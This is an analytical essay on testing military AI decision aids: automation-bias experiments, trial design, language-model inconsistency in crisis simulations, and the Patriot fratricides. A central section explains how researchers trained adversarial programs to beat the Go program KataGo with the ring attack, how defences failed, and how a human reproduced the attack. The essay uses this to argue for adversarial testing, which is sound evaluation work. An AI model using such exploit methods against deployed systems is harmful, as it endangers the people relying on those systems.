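*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a May 2025 experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Each cadet identified a military target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were better at judging when to rely on the algorithm than 702 members of the public of similar age and education, who had done the same experiment in nine countries.

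Kahn and colleagues think that military education and experience with AI may explain the difference, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets could also have differed before they arrived at West Point, and only 45 per cent of those invited completed the survey. Cadets lack the experience of naval officers, and a short survey doesn't reproduce the pressure of a ship's control room.

The design is still useful for measuring the effect of advice. Researchers can record each person's answers before and after the advice, then count how often a wrong answer became right and how often a right answer became wrong. The difference between the two counts is an estimate of how much the advice helped that person. But people may improve just by looking at a problem again, so researchers also need a group that reconsiders its answers without advice.

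Kahn and colleagues also cite the Vincennes as a case of people wrongly rejecting a machine's output. They write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the airliner as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own judgement instead and shot it down. Hutchins and colleagues put more emphasis on the ambiguity of such encounters, in which an aircraft's height, speed and failure to answer warnings can each have several explanations.

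### A trial that would measure advisory value

None of these experiments gave naval officers advice from a strong game-playing agent. A trial that did could randomly assign officers to no aid, a simple aid or the AI aid, and give every group the same scenarios, sensors and time limits. Random assignment matters because officers who volunteer to use AI may differ from those who don't.

The simple aid could rank contacts by how soon they could reach the ship and remind the officer of the planned responses. It should look like the AI aid and show the same number of options. TADMUS suggests that clearer displays help by themselves, and St. John's experiment shows that a plain list can change what officers do. Suppose the group with no aid gets 70 per cent of decisions right, the group with the simple aid 79 and the group with the AI aid 83. The AI aid's advisory value is 13 points, but a navy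 could get nine of those points from the simple aid, which is easy to program.

The groups also need equal training. *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* (Johnston, Paris and Smith, 1999) describes a planned final TADMUS experiment with eight six-person teams in each of two groups. One group would use the standard simulator for a day. The other would also have the TADMUS displays, plus about five and a half hours of training in decision-making and teamwork, spread over two days. If the second group did better, the comparison could not show whether the displays or the training had helped. Five other teams had used the displays without the training in 1998, but mainly to try out the procedure.

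A trial should have officers both answer short questions and fight whole battles. For the short questions, the designers would stop the scenario and ask for a decision to which they know the right answer, such as whether an aircraft is an airliner. Whole battles produce far fewer results per hour, but they would show whether officers can carry out the aid's plan after accepting it. In both, a right answer that comes after the missile has hit should count as wrong.

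Experts will need to mark some decisions, and they should not know which aid the officer had. Johnston and colleagues say that getting their raters to agree was a major challenge, and they had to redesign the scoring sheets and retrain the raters. Researchers should also run the agent alone on the same questions and battles, because they need its score to test for complementarity.

The number of officers needed depends mostly on how small a difference the navy wants to detect. Suppose each officer answers 20 questions and officers' scores have a standard deviation of 13 percentage points. About 16 officers in each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 13-point difference between the AI aid and no aid. For the same chance of detecting a 5-point difference between the AI aid and the simple one, the navy would need about 106 officers in each group, or 318 across all three groups.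 If it tested six-person teams whose scores varied as much as single officers' do, it would need more than 1,900 people.

The test would need fewer people if each officer tried every condition, because each could be compared with themselves. The TADMUS teams each tried two conditions. But officers might later use what the AI aid had taught them when working without it, which would make its advisory value look smaller. The scenarios would also have to differ between conditions, since all the officers in St. John's study remembered the snapshots they had already seen.

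The trial should let the AI aid make mistakes at its usual rate. If it is wrong 15 per cent of the time, each officer will see about three wrong recommendations in 20 questions. A group of 106 officers will see about 318 in total, enough for a reasonable estimate of the share that officers correct. If researchers added more mistakes and officers noticed eight in one session, they would probably start rejecting good advice too.

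In the whole battles, the agent that advises Blue should not also play Red, because its advice would then rest on an unusually accurate model of the enemy. Once the Mindgame Tournament is over, the Marine Corps University could invite its entrants to such a trial, since they will already know Command PE and have a record of unaided games. The Strategy Robot agent could advise them, but their opponents should be people or a program from another developer.

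## How reliable a strong player is against the unexpected

An aid that improves officers' decisions on average can still fail disastrously in a few battles. Suppose agent A wins 90 per cent of 1,000 test games, and its 100 losses are mostly close fights. Agent B wins 95 per cent, but all 50 of its losses happen when a small boat approaches from behind a merchant ship. B is stronger on average, but an enemy who discovers the pattern can send a boat behind a merchant ship in every battle, and B will then lose almost all of them. Reliability depends on how badly an agent fails, how often, and whether someone else can make it happen again.

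### The attack on KataGo

The best-documented failure of this kind comes from Go, a game in which players take turns placing stones to surround territory and capture enemy stones by enclosing them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself and is far better than any human in normal games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo.

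The attacking program played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run that network on any position but did not inspect its weights. They trained the attacker first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones as it improved.

Their first attacker tricked KataGo into ending the game too soon by passing. It won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without search, but a simple rule against early passing stopped it completely. The researchers then trained a new attacker against the protected version and found a more serious weakness. This attacker lets KataGo build a ring-shaped group of stones, then encloses the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often detects the danger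 only one move before it loses the group.

This attacker won 97 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo at a search setting that makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players. Deeper search helped, but KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games when it examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer. Training the attacker took about 14 per cent as much computing as training KataGo.

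The attacker itself plays Go badly. Tony Wang, a Go novice and one of the researchers, beat it by 65.5 and 36.5 points in two games from *Human games*, the researchers' collection of game records.

A person can also carry out the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, studied the attacker's games and then played KataGo without a computer's help. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* reports that he won 14 of 15 games. On a public server he beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90 per cent of the time, and he also won after giving it a head start of nine stones. By contrast, Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) describes a match in which Shin, the world's strongest professional, received two stones and extra time to make the contest roughly even. He won 2–1. KataGo had improved a great deal between the two events, so they aren't directly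 comparable, but the amateur who knew the attack won from a far worse starting position than Shin had.

### How later defences fared

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 per cent of its practice games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning. After further training against the improved KataGo, the attacker was winning again, in 47 per cent of games.

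In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two more defences. In one, an attacker and a defender took turns learning to beat each other for nine rounds. In the other, they built a new Go program on a transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's usual type caused the weakness. The table combines their results with those of Wang's team.

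| Defence | Attack trained against it | Positions searched per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None against the ring (2022) | Ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| None against the ring (2022) | Ring | 10 million | 72% |
| Practice on ring positions (May 2023) | Ring, after more training | 4,096 | 47% |
| More practice (December 2023) | Ring, after more training | 4,096 | 65% |
| More practice (December 2023) | A new trick involving a "gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
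| More practice (May 2024) | A larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | The same attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | The last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | Ring, after more training | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder, as the drop from 81 to 4 per cent shows, but every defended program still lost often to at least one newly trained attacker. The attack on the nine-round version that needed the least computing used less than 5 per cent as much as the program it beat. Tseng and colleagues concluded that it is easy to defend against a fixed attack but much harder to defend against an opponent who can keep looking for new ones. If a navy showed that its agent could withstand a known attack, that would therefore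 be only weak evidence that it could withstand a new one.

KataGo's developer offers an explanation in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary of this work. Rings vary in size, what is inside them and how many escape routes each group has, so there are a huge number of cases. These cases rarely come up in self-play, so KataGo gets too little practice to learn them, including some that people find simple.

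The latest versions of KataGo may not have the ring weakness. KataGo's training site reports that the project began moving its practice games to transformer networks in August 2026 because they are stronger and more efficient. Its notes on the change don't mention the weakness, and no test of the new networks against freshly trained attackers seems to be public. The transformer that Tseng's team beat in 2024 was a much weaker player, so its losses don't show whether the new networks can be beaten the same way.

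Go programs may also be unusually vulnerable, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that the equilibrium methods used in poker could be more robust, which would help an agent descended from Libratus. Niemeijer won only one of 20 games against Ataraxos, which is encouraging. But KataGo had been in public use for about three years before a program found the ring attack, so one person could easily miss a similar weakness in 20 games. A stronger test would be to train an attacker against a frozen copy of Ataraxos.

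*Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) provides some evidence from another game, the card game Legends of Code and Magic. Agents that were closely matched when they played each other were 28 points apart against a program trained to exploit them. The researchers trained that program only once against each agent, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, nobody could have predicted the gap from the head-to-head results.

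### Enemies look for weaknesses

Most tournament opponents play in ordinary ways, so a rare weakness may never come up. If an agent has a flaw that appears by chance in one ordinary game out of 10,000, a test of 300 games has about a 3 per cent chance of revealing it. But an enemy who knows about the flaw can try to trigger it in every battle, so its rarity in testing gives the fleet little protection.

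The enemy may also obtain the software, for example by stealing it from a contractor or recovering it from a captured ship. The attack on KataGo required only the ability to run KataGo, and Pelrine needed only records of its losses. An attacker might also practise on a different agent. Without further training, the program that learned to beat KataGo won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman Go programs. Those rates are low, but the program loses to novices, and a player that weak would normally win no games. People have since used the ring attack to beat several other leading programs.

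An enemy commander would have a harder task than Pelrine, who could see the whole board and lose a game without consequences. The commander would have to lure a fleet into the right position with incomplete information and perhaps only one chance. Slow naval simulations would also make it take longer to train an attacker, but they would slow the navy's own efforts to find the weakness first.

A navy should therefore test its agent against deliberate attacks before installing it on a ship. It could train an attacking program, as Wang's team did, or hire people to look for tricks and reward them for each one that works repeatedly. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a cheaper method called MADRID, which searches for game settings in which an existing agent fails, without training an opponent. The Mindgame Tournament could also help. A player who beats the agent five times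 in the same way would be more useful to the evaluators than five players who each win once by luck.

### New weapons, lost data and false tracks

Conditions can also change without anyone targeting the agent, as when a new missile enters service. An agent may fail to adjust even if its developers give it the right information, as the gift attack on KataGo shows. Most versions of Go forbid moves that would repeat an earlier position. KataGo had trained under this rule, and one of its inputs marked the moves that the rule made illegal. But the rule almost never affects who wins, and KataGo's developer found that changing it did not change the network's forecasts in positions from the attack. A naval evaluator could run a similar check. If an agent keeps its ships equally far from the enemy whether the enemy's missiles can fly 150 or 300 kilometres, it is probably ignoring their range.

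Missing data can be just as misleading. If an agent's radars always worked during training, an empty area on its map usually meant empty sea. When the enemy jams a radar, an area may look just as empty, and the agent may send a tanker through it. Developers can add an input showing when each area was last searched, and make sensors fail during training so that the agent learns to use that input.

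Random equipment failures may still be too gentle a test. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) trained agents by self-play in small games, mostly simplified poker, then let an adversary remove some of their actions. In one family of poker games, removing carefully chosen actions was 2.2 times as effective as removing random ones in a version with 50 states, and 4.8 times as effective in a version with 5,531. More training didn't let the agents recover. These games are tiny compared with a carrier battle, so the ratios won't carry over, but an enemy choosing which airfield or data link to attack would also do more harm than random failures.

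Decoys cause a different problem, because the agent has learned how often to expect them. Suppose that during training nine out of ten contacts of a certain kind were real ships, and that a real ship was four times as likely as a decoy to produce a particular radar pattern. When the agent sees that pattern, it should put the odds of a real ship at 9 × 4 = 36 to 1, or about 97 per cent. Now suppose the enemy makes six out of ten such contacts decoys, and these produce the pattern as often as real ships do. The true chance is then 40 per cent. An agent that still relies on its training will be 97 per cent confident and may waste most of its missiles on decoys.

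Showing the commander the agent's confidence wouldn't help, because the same error affects both the confidence figure and the recommendation. KataGo likewise had high confidence almost until its ring of stones was captured. Evaluators should therefore compare an agent's stated confidence with its actual results separately for each changed condition, including unfamiliar decoys, failed sensors and scenarios that the developers have never seen.

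### Language models that change their advice

An aid based on a language model can be unreliable even when its briefing stays the same. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) asked five models to advise the President in a version of Lamparth's earlier game about a US–China crisis near Taiwan. The models wrote their advice freely instead of choosing from a list. In each of 20 simulations, a model answered the same briefing 20 times.

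The researchers used software to compare the meaning of every pair of answers and give each pair an inconsistency score, from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones. To interpret the scores, they first altered some ordinary answers. Replacing words with synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, rearranging sentences gave 0.17, and changing the meaning while keeping similar wording gave 0.37. They took a score of 0.25 or more as a sign that the advice differed in substance, and all five models showed differences that large.

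Language models choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Lowering it from the usual 1 to 0.2 reduced the inconsistency but left clear differences. Even at zero, rewording the briefing without changing its meaning changed the advice. Two officers describing the same crisis in their own words could receive different recommendations.

Answers with a high score can still partly agree. In one pair of GPT-4 answers that scored 0.73, both advised the President to go to the United Nations. But one recommended withdrawing the damaged destroyer and sending no more personnel for now, while the other recommended speeding up the delivery of automated weapons and letting crews use flares and sound cannons. This variety can be useful to a planner who asks several times to gather ideas, but it is more worrying for a commander who asks once,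 because the advice then depends partly on luck.

The five models are old now, but newer ones have a similar problem. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models from 2025 and early 2026, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on questions about nuclear policy. When a question described a crisis, the model had to choose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. The researchers asked each question five times, with the options in random order.

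On average, a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. The figure was 72 per cent for Gemini and 25 per cent for DeepSeek. For an average of 24 per cent of the questions, a model's five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options.

Five identical answers is a strict standard, because a model that gave its most common answer 85 per cent of the time would meet it on only about 44 per cent of questions. Switching between nuclear and non-nuclear options is harder to excuse, although nearly all the nuclear choices were threats. Consistency doesn't make a model safe. Gemini was the most consistent in crises, but it chose to use nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers.

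The two studies measured different things, so they can't show whether models have become more consistent since 2024. Jensen and colleagues also used multiple-choice questions, but a staff would normally ask follow-up questions before acting.

Broad patterns in models' behavior may be more stable than their individual answers. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) had four models play repeated games about war and peace. The models differed greatly in how often they went to war, but all four did so more often when there were several rival powers, by 5 to 30 percentage points. An analyst who runs hundreds of games can use a pattern like that, but a commander who gets a single recommendation in a crisis can't average out the variation.

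### What 300 clean games prove

Suppose an agent plays 300 games without a serious failure, such as losing a carrier through a mistake that any competent officer would have avoided. Its true failure rate could still be above zero. As with the five straight dogfight wins, the limit comes from the chance of an unbroken run. If each game has a chance p of failure, the chance of n clean games is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting this to 5 per cent gives the 95 per cent upper bound:

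(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 300 games the bound is 3/300, or 1 per cent, so a record with no serious failures is still compatible with one in every 100 battles. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 games without a serious failure. A single failure in the 300 games would raise the bound to about 1.6 per cent.

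Many studies of language models are far smaller than this. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne's study of simulated nuclear crises, consists of 21 games. That is enough to find behaviour that occurs in most games, as nuclear use did. But a disastrous behaviour that never appeared in those 21 games could still occur in up to 13 per cent of games.

The formula also requires the games to be independent, and 300 games on the Mindgame Tournament's two scenarios would not be. Suppose the agent either always fails in a given scenario or never does. After one clean game in each scenario, the other 298 games add no information. With n = 2, the exact upper bound on the share of scenarios in which the agent fails is 78 per cent.

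Real games would fall in between, because players do different things in the same scenario. If differences between scenarios account for a tenth of the variation in failures, the earlier formula reduces the effective number of games from 300 to about 19, and the bound rises from 1 per cent to roughly 15 per cent. Jensen and colleagues allowed for the same problem by basing their margins of error on their 151 scenarios rather than on the roughly 380,000 answers they collected.

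A better test would run 300 different scenarios once each, with varied weapons, weather, starting positions and opponents. Even then, the bound would apply only to battles like those in the test, and evaluators would have to restart the count after any update that might change the agent's behaviour. The bound would not cover an enemy who had studied the agent, so evaluators need to test it with deliberate attacks as well as many ordinary games.

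### Comparing the errors of people and agents

Human commanders also fail unpredictably. The crews of the Vincennes and the Stark were trained, yet each made a disastrous mistake about an approaching aircraft. A navy that rejected every agent with a possible flaw would demand more of software than of its officers. But a fair comparison has to cover the kinds of errors that agents and humans make, as well as how many.

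The invented figures below show how an average can hide the difference. The costs are in points, like those in a simulation.

| Error | Cost of each | Officers' errors per 1,000 battles | Agent's errors per 1,000 battles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasting a salvo | 1 | 300 | 50 |
| Losing an escort needlessly | 20 | 20 | 5 |
| Losing a carrier needlessly | 100 | 2 | 6 |
| Total cost | | 900 | 750 |

The agent has the lower total cost but loses a carrier three times as often. If an enemy learned to cause that error in one battle out of ten, the agent would needlessly lose about 100 carriers per 1,000 battles, and its total cost would rise above 10,000.

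It also matters whether errors happen together. Suppose a navy has 20 groups of ships at sea, each with a 5 per cent chance of a disastrous mistake in a war's first battle. On average, one group fails. If the groups have human commanders whose mistakes are independent, the chance that four or more fail is about 1.6 per cent. If all 20 follow copies of one agent, and the enemy has a 5 per cent chance of finding a flaw in it in time, the navy has a 5 per cent chance of losing all 20. Officers share training and doctrine, so their mistakes are not fully independent, but the officers are much less alike than copies of a program.

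Once developers fix a flaw in the software, they can send the correction to every ship, while retraining every officer could take months. The KataGo results suggest that such a correction would work against the known trick but might not stop the next one.

Comparing how often officers and an agent make rare errors takes many ordinary battles. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between two and six lost carriers per 1,000 battles, evaluators would need about 3,900 battles each for the officers and the agent. They could learn more by putting both into a few hundred difficult situations, such as a sudden radar failure, a convincing decoy or a weapon nobody has seen before. Experts who don't know whether an officer or the agent was in command could then rate how serious each error was and judge whether a competent officer would have avoided it.

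Evaluators should also repeat some situations in disguise to see whether the same error recurs. This would fill a gap in research on language models, because Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. Lamparth's experts often disagreed with one another, but that doesn't show how often one expert would give different advice about the same crisis a month later.

Finally, the opponents should have the same chance to study the agent and the officers. If they receive 100 of the agent's past games and time to look for a weakness, they should receive 100 games by each officer and the same amount of time. An officer may have a habit as easy to exploit as KataGo's weakness with ring-shaped groups, though an enemy who found it could use it only against that officer.

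## Trust and oversight when commanders use such aids

Officers can correct an agent's mistakes only if they have time to check its advice and some reason to doubt it. The AI aids that armed forces already use are reducing that time. At African Lion 2026, a US-led exercise in Morocco with 30 partner nations, staff used Maven, a Pentagon system built by Palantir. Maven gathers battlefield data, searches for patterns and helps commanders decide what to target. In CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026), Lieutenant Colonel Ramon Leonguerrero says his team took three minutes to make a decision that might have taken two or three hours five years earlier. A person approved the target and ordered an artillery unit to fire.

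That would be 40 to 60 times faster, but it is one officer's estimate from a single drill. He compared the drill with older methods, not with another staff doing the same task without Maven. The report also gives no error rate and doesn't show how much of the three minutes was left for checking the target. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier case in which 20 people using Maven matched a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had needed more than 2,000. If both teams handled the same number of targets, each person using Maven handled more than 100 times as many. The software did much of that work, but the 20 people had to do any checks it left to them.

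In 2021, the Royal Navy tested two missile-defence aids at sea on the destroyer HMS Dragon and the frigate HMS Lancaster. Scott (2021) describes both as tactical decision aids. Startle helps sailors watch the air around the ship by giving them alerts and recommendations. Sycoiea ranks the threats and recommends a weapon for each, as in the earlier example with three interceptors. The trial included a live supersonic missile threat, according to the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence used at sea for first time*.

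The Royal Navy's *Navy tests artificial intelligence against supersonic missiles* (2021) claims that the software helps a team to identify missiles and choose weapons faster than "even the most experienced operator". A missile flying at twice the speed of sound would cover the last 28 kilometres in about 41 seconds, so speed matters a great deal. Leading Seaman Sean Brooks, who used the software on Lancaster, said he could identify threats more quickly than usual and "even outwit the operations room". The announcement gives no times or error rates to support these claims, so readers cannot judge whether Brooks was right to trust the software.

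### Trust, reliance and warranted reliance

Trust is the belief that an aid will work as it should, while reliance is what an officer does with its advice. An officer who distrusts an aid may still follow it because there is no time to do anything else, and one who trusts it may check every recommendation because the ship's orders require it. A questionnaire about trust therefore can't show how officers will behave when a missile is approaching.

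An officer is right to rely on an aid when following it gives a better expected result than the officer's other options. That depends on the officer as well as the aid. If all errors are equally harmful, an officer who would be right 60 per cent of the time should follow an aid that is right 80 per cent of the time, but one who would be right 90 per cent of the time should not. It also depends on how much time the officer has. An officer with five minutes can ask another ship's crew what they see, which may be better than either following the aid or guessing.

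Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine, either by accepting its output without enough checking or by missing what it does not flag. It can lead to errors of commission, such as firing at an airliner because the aid labelled it hostile, and errors of omission, such as overlooking an attacker because no alarm sounded. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to rely too little on a machine, rejecting advice that is better than one's own judgement.

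### Patriot in 2003

Crews can find it hard to know when to rely on an aid, as the US Army's Patriot crews did during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Patriot shoots down aircraft and missiles from the ground, and its crews destroyed two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes the first case. The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait at night when a Patriot battery detected it. The symbol on the battery crew's screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, heading straight for them. The crew sent a signal requesting identification and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and fired in what they believed was self-defence.

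Several safeguards should have prevented this, but all of them failed.

| Safeguard | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Software that classified objects by their flight path | Its criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so a descending jet could match them |
| The Tornado's encrypted identification signal | The equipment had a fault that its crew didn't know about |
| A second, unencrypted signal | The battery had not loaded the codes for it |
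| Information from headquarters | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States |
| Review by the crew | Training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system |

The British inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting could have killed them if the object had been a real missile. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the crew had followed the rules of engagement and that the US investigation likewise found no negligence.

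The F/A-18 case shows that adding reviewers doesn't necessarily help. A Washington Post report in the AI Incident Database says that operators at two Patriot batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. Three people who each had an independent 10 per cent chance of error would all be wrong only once in 1,000 cases, but the second and third opinions add very little if everyone is looking at the same misleading track.

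The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, thought Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for a war in which Iraq fired few missiles and coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. US Patriot units fired on nine missiles and two allied aircraft. They shot down about one friendly flight in 20,500, but 18 per cent of their engagements (two of 11) were mistakes. A crew deciding whether to fire needed to know the 18 per cent figure. If the units had engaged 900 enemy missiles and made the same two mistakes, only 0.2 per cent of their engagements would have been mistakes, and crews could have had good reason to rely on the same system much more.

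The board also judged Patriot's defence against missiles a substantial success. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. A crew that distrusted the software enough to question every track might have saved the Tornado, but it might also have let a missile through.

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) examines how the crews came to trust the system so much. Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, investigated the losses at the request of the general in charge of Patriot training, who was worried about his operators' "absolute trust in automation". He found that operational tests had already shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft. The developers had not fully fixed the problem, and the crews' training did not warn them about it. The crews practised fixed drills instead, and the Army often gave important positions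 to inexperienced people.

Hawley warned against blaming the operators too much, since they had largely done what the Army had taught them. Ding (2024) argues more broadly that several military accidents, including the Patriot losses and the Vincennes shootdown, stemmed from decisions software developers had made long before, often with little input from users. This seems right for the Tornado. Whoever chose the broad criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles may have been best placed to prevent its loss, and had much more time to think than the operators did.

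### Experiments on automation bias

Accidents show that people can rely too much on an aid, but not how often they do. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants did not have to be military officers. They looked at pictures of aircraft and used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether each was friendly or hostile.

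After five practice rounds with feedback, each person did ten rounds with a time limit of seven or ten seconds. As in the later West Point study, they could usually change their answer after advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right. They also described the adviser either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still going through it.

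Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received advice. When the adviser was an AI, those with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with somewhat more and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI and that greater knowledge makes them more careful. The effect of greater knowledge is less certain, because only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly.

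The main results show who switches most readily to follow advice. Because switching isn't always a mistake, these results can't identify who relies on advice when they shouldn't.

Horowitz and Kahn argued that members of the public were suitable subjects because relatively junior personnel identify aircraft and the task needed no special expertise. The West Point study casts some doubt on this argument. The table below compares its cadets with the young, university-educated people from the first experiment.

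| | Members of the public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Trust in AI, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Changed their answer after advice | 23% | 14% |
| Estimated chance of following wrong AI advice in easier rounds | 18% | 8% |

The two groups trusted AI about equally but relied on it to different degrees, so their trust scores would not have predicted their behaviour. A clear gap in reliance remains in the last row's estimates, which adjust for practice scores. This adjustment matters because the public did barely better than a coin toss in practice, so they had more reason to change their answers. The remaining gap could still come from something other than military training, since the public took the test in 2022, before ChatGPT became widely known, and the cadets took it in 2025.

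Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of the easier rounds, which probably overstates algorithm aversion. The researchers counted people as following advice only if they switched answers, and the cadets' 516 rounds are almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which they received any AI advice. The figure therefore seems to include cadets who were already right and kept their answer when the AI agreed.

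There is less evidence about serving officers. Kahn and colleagues mention attitude surveys in which military respondents were open to AI but cautious about how to use and supervise it. In St. John's experiment with 16 navy officers, a list of suggested responses could change the orders they gave. Nobody in these studies had to watch a quiet screen for hours, so the studies provide little evidence about errors of omission.

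### How speed, workload and praise weaken review

A short deadline makes it rational to check less. Suppose p is the chance that a recommendation is wrong, q is the chance that a check would reveal the mistake, H is the harm the check would then prevent, and D is the cost of the delay. Checking is worthwhile when:

p × q × H > D

An officer may have good reason to check a more accurate aid less often, so doing so is not necessarily a sign of automation bias. If each mistake loses 1,000 points, a check catches half the mistakes and the delay loses 5 points, then checking an aid that is wrong 2 per cent of the time saves 10 points on average and is worth doing. Checking an aid that is wrong only 0.5 per cent of the time saves 2.5 points, which is less than the delay loses.

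The average can hide the difficult cases. Suppose the aid is wrong about 20 per cent of aircraft whose identification equipment has failed. Checking one of those saves 100 points, so the officer should check it even if doing so has considerable drawbacks. An officer who has seen the aid get hundreds of ordinary contacts right may not notice that this one is different. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

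A heavier workload makes this worse, as with the thousands of plans in DASH 2. If 120 recommendations arrive in an hour and a proper check takes two minutes, an officer can check at most a quarter of them. The rules may still require a person to approve every recommendation, but most approvals will be given without a proper check.

A claim that the aid "beats experts" could weaken review further. In the aircraft experiments, describing the adviser as extensively tested made the public slightly more likely to switch, by less than two percentage points when the adviser was an AI. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when they read that description. The researchers had assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the "tested" advisers were no more accurate than the others. Kahn and colleagues still take the cadets' response as a sign of good judgement, because people should rely more on a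 tested system.

Suppose an agent beats 90 per cent of the entrants in the Mindgame Tournament, and a navy then adapts it to advise on identifying aircraft. An officer couldn't learn from the label "beats 90 per cent of officers" how often the aid mistakes an airliner for a fighter. A better label would give the aid's error rate for the decision the officer is about to make, and the conditions under which that rate was measured.

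### Remedies

One remedy is to show how confident the aid is, but the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed found no significant benefit from this on average. The Patriot cases suggest why the figure might mislead. Nine of the 11 US engagements in 2003 were against real missiles, so an overall confidence figure based on those results would have been about 82 per cent. All nine were ballistic missiles, and the only object that a US crew shot down as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado. A single figure for the whole system would not have shown that the ballistic missile classification was usually right but the anti-radiation missile classification was wrong the only time a US crew fired on it.

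The screen could also show alternative explanations. When the Tornado failed to answer, it might have listed "friendly aircraft with faulty equipment" beside "anti-radiation missile", along with what the crew could check to tell them apart. The crew could then have spent their minute on those checks. The list must be short, but its designers must think to include the right alternative, since St. John's results suggest that officers may not consider one that is missing.

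Designers can also ask officers for their own judgement before showing the aid's. The aircraft experiments did this in every round, which may have made people less likely to follow bad advice than they would be with an ordinary aid that shows its answer first. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that designs work best when they make people think critically and check the output themselves. Simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust. Asking for a judgement first takes a few seconds, so it suits a staff choosing a course of action better than a crew with a missile 41 seconds away.

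Crews have to do most of their preparation for very fast decisions in advance. Hawley reports that the Defense Science Board wanted Patriot crews to train on confusing scenarios that included surprises. A naval version could include an airliner with broken identification equipment, a jammed radar and a decoy that the aid is known to misidentify. It should also include strange-looking tracks that turn out to be real missiles, or crews may learn to distrust every unusual warning. Officers who overrule the aid too often could see a record of the times they were wrong to do so.

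The aid can also check the officer's decisions. Some targeting experts hope that software will compare a proposed target with public sources such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to review, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026. The officer would decide first, and the software would then check for reasons to stop. Automation bias could still occur if officers treated the absence of a warning as proof that the target was safe to attack.

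Researchers can use logs to check whether any of these remedies work. The US Air Force first used a system called WarMatrix in a wargame with more than 150 participants that ended on 27 March 2026. Jamison (2026), in *Air Force Completes GE 26 Wargame, Debuts WarMatrix Platform*, relays the service's claims that WarMatrix keeps people in charge and makes decisions, evidence and results easier to trace, but includes no test of them. A traceable wargame would still be useful for studying reliance on AI advice, because the organisers can find out afterwards which advice was right.

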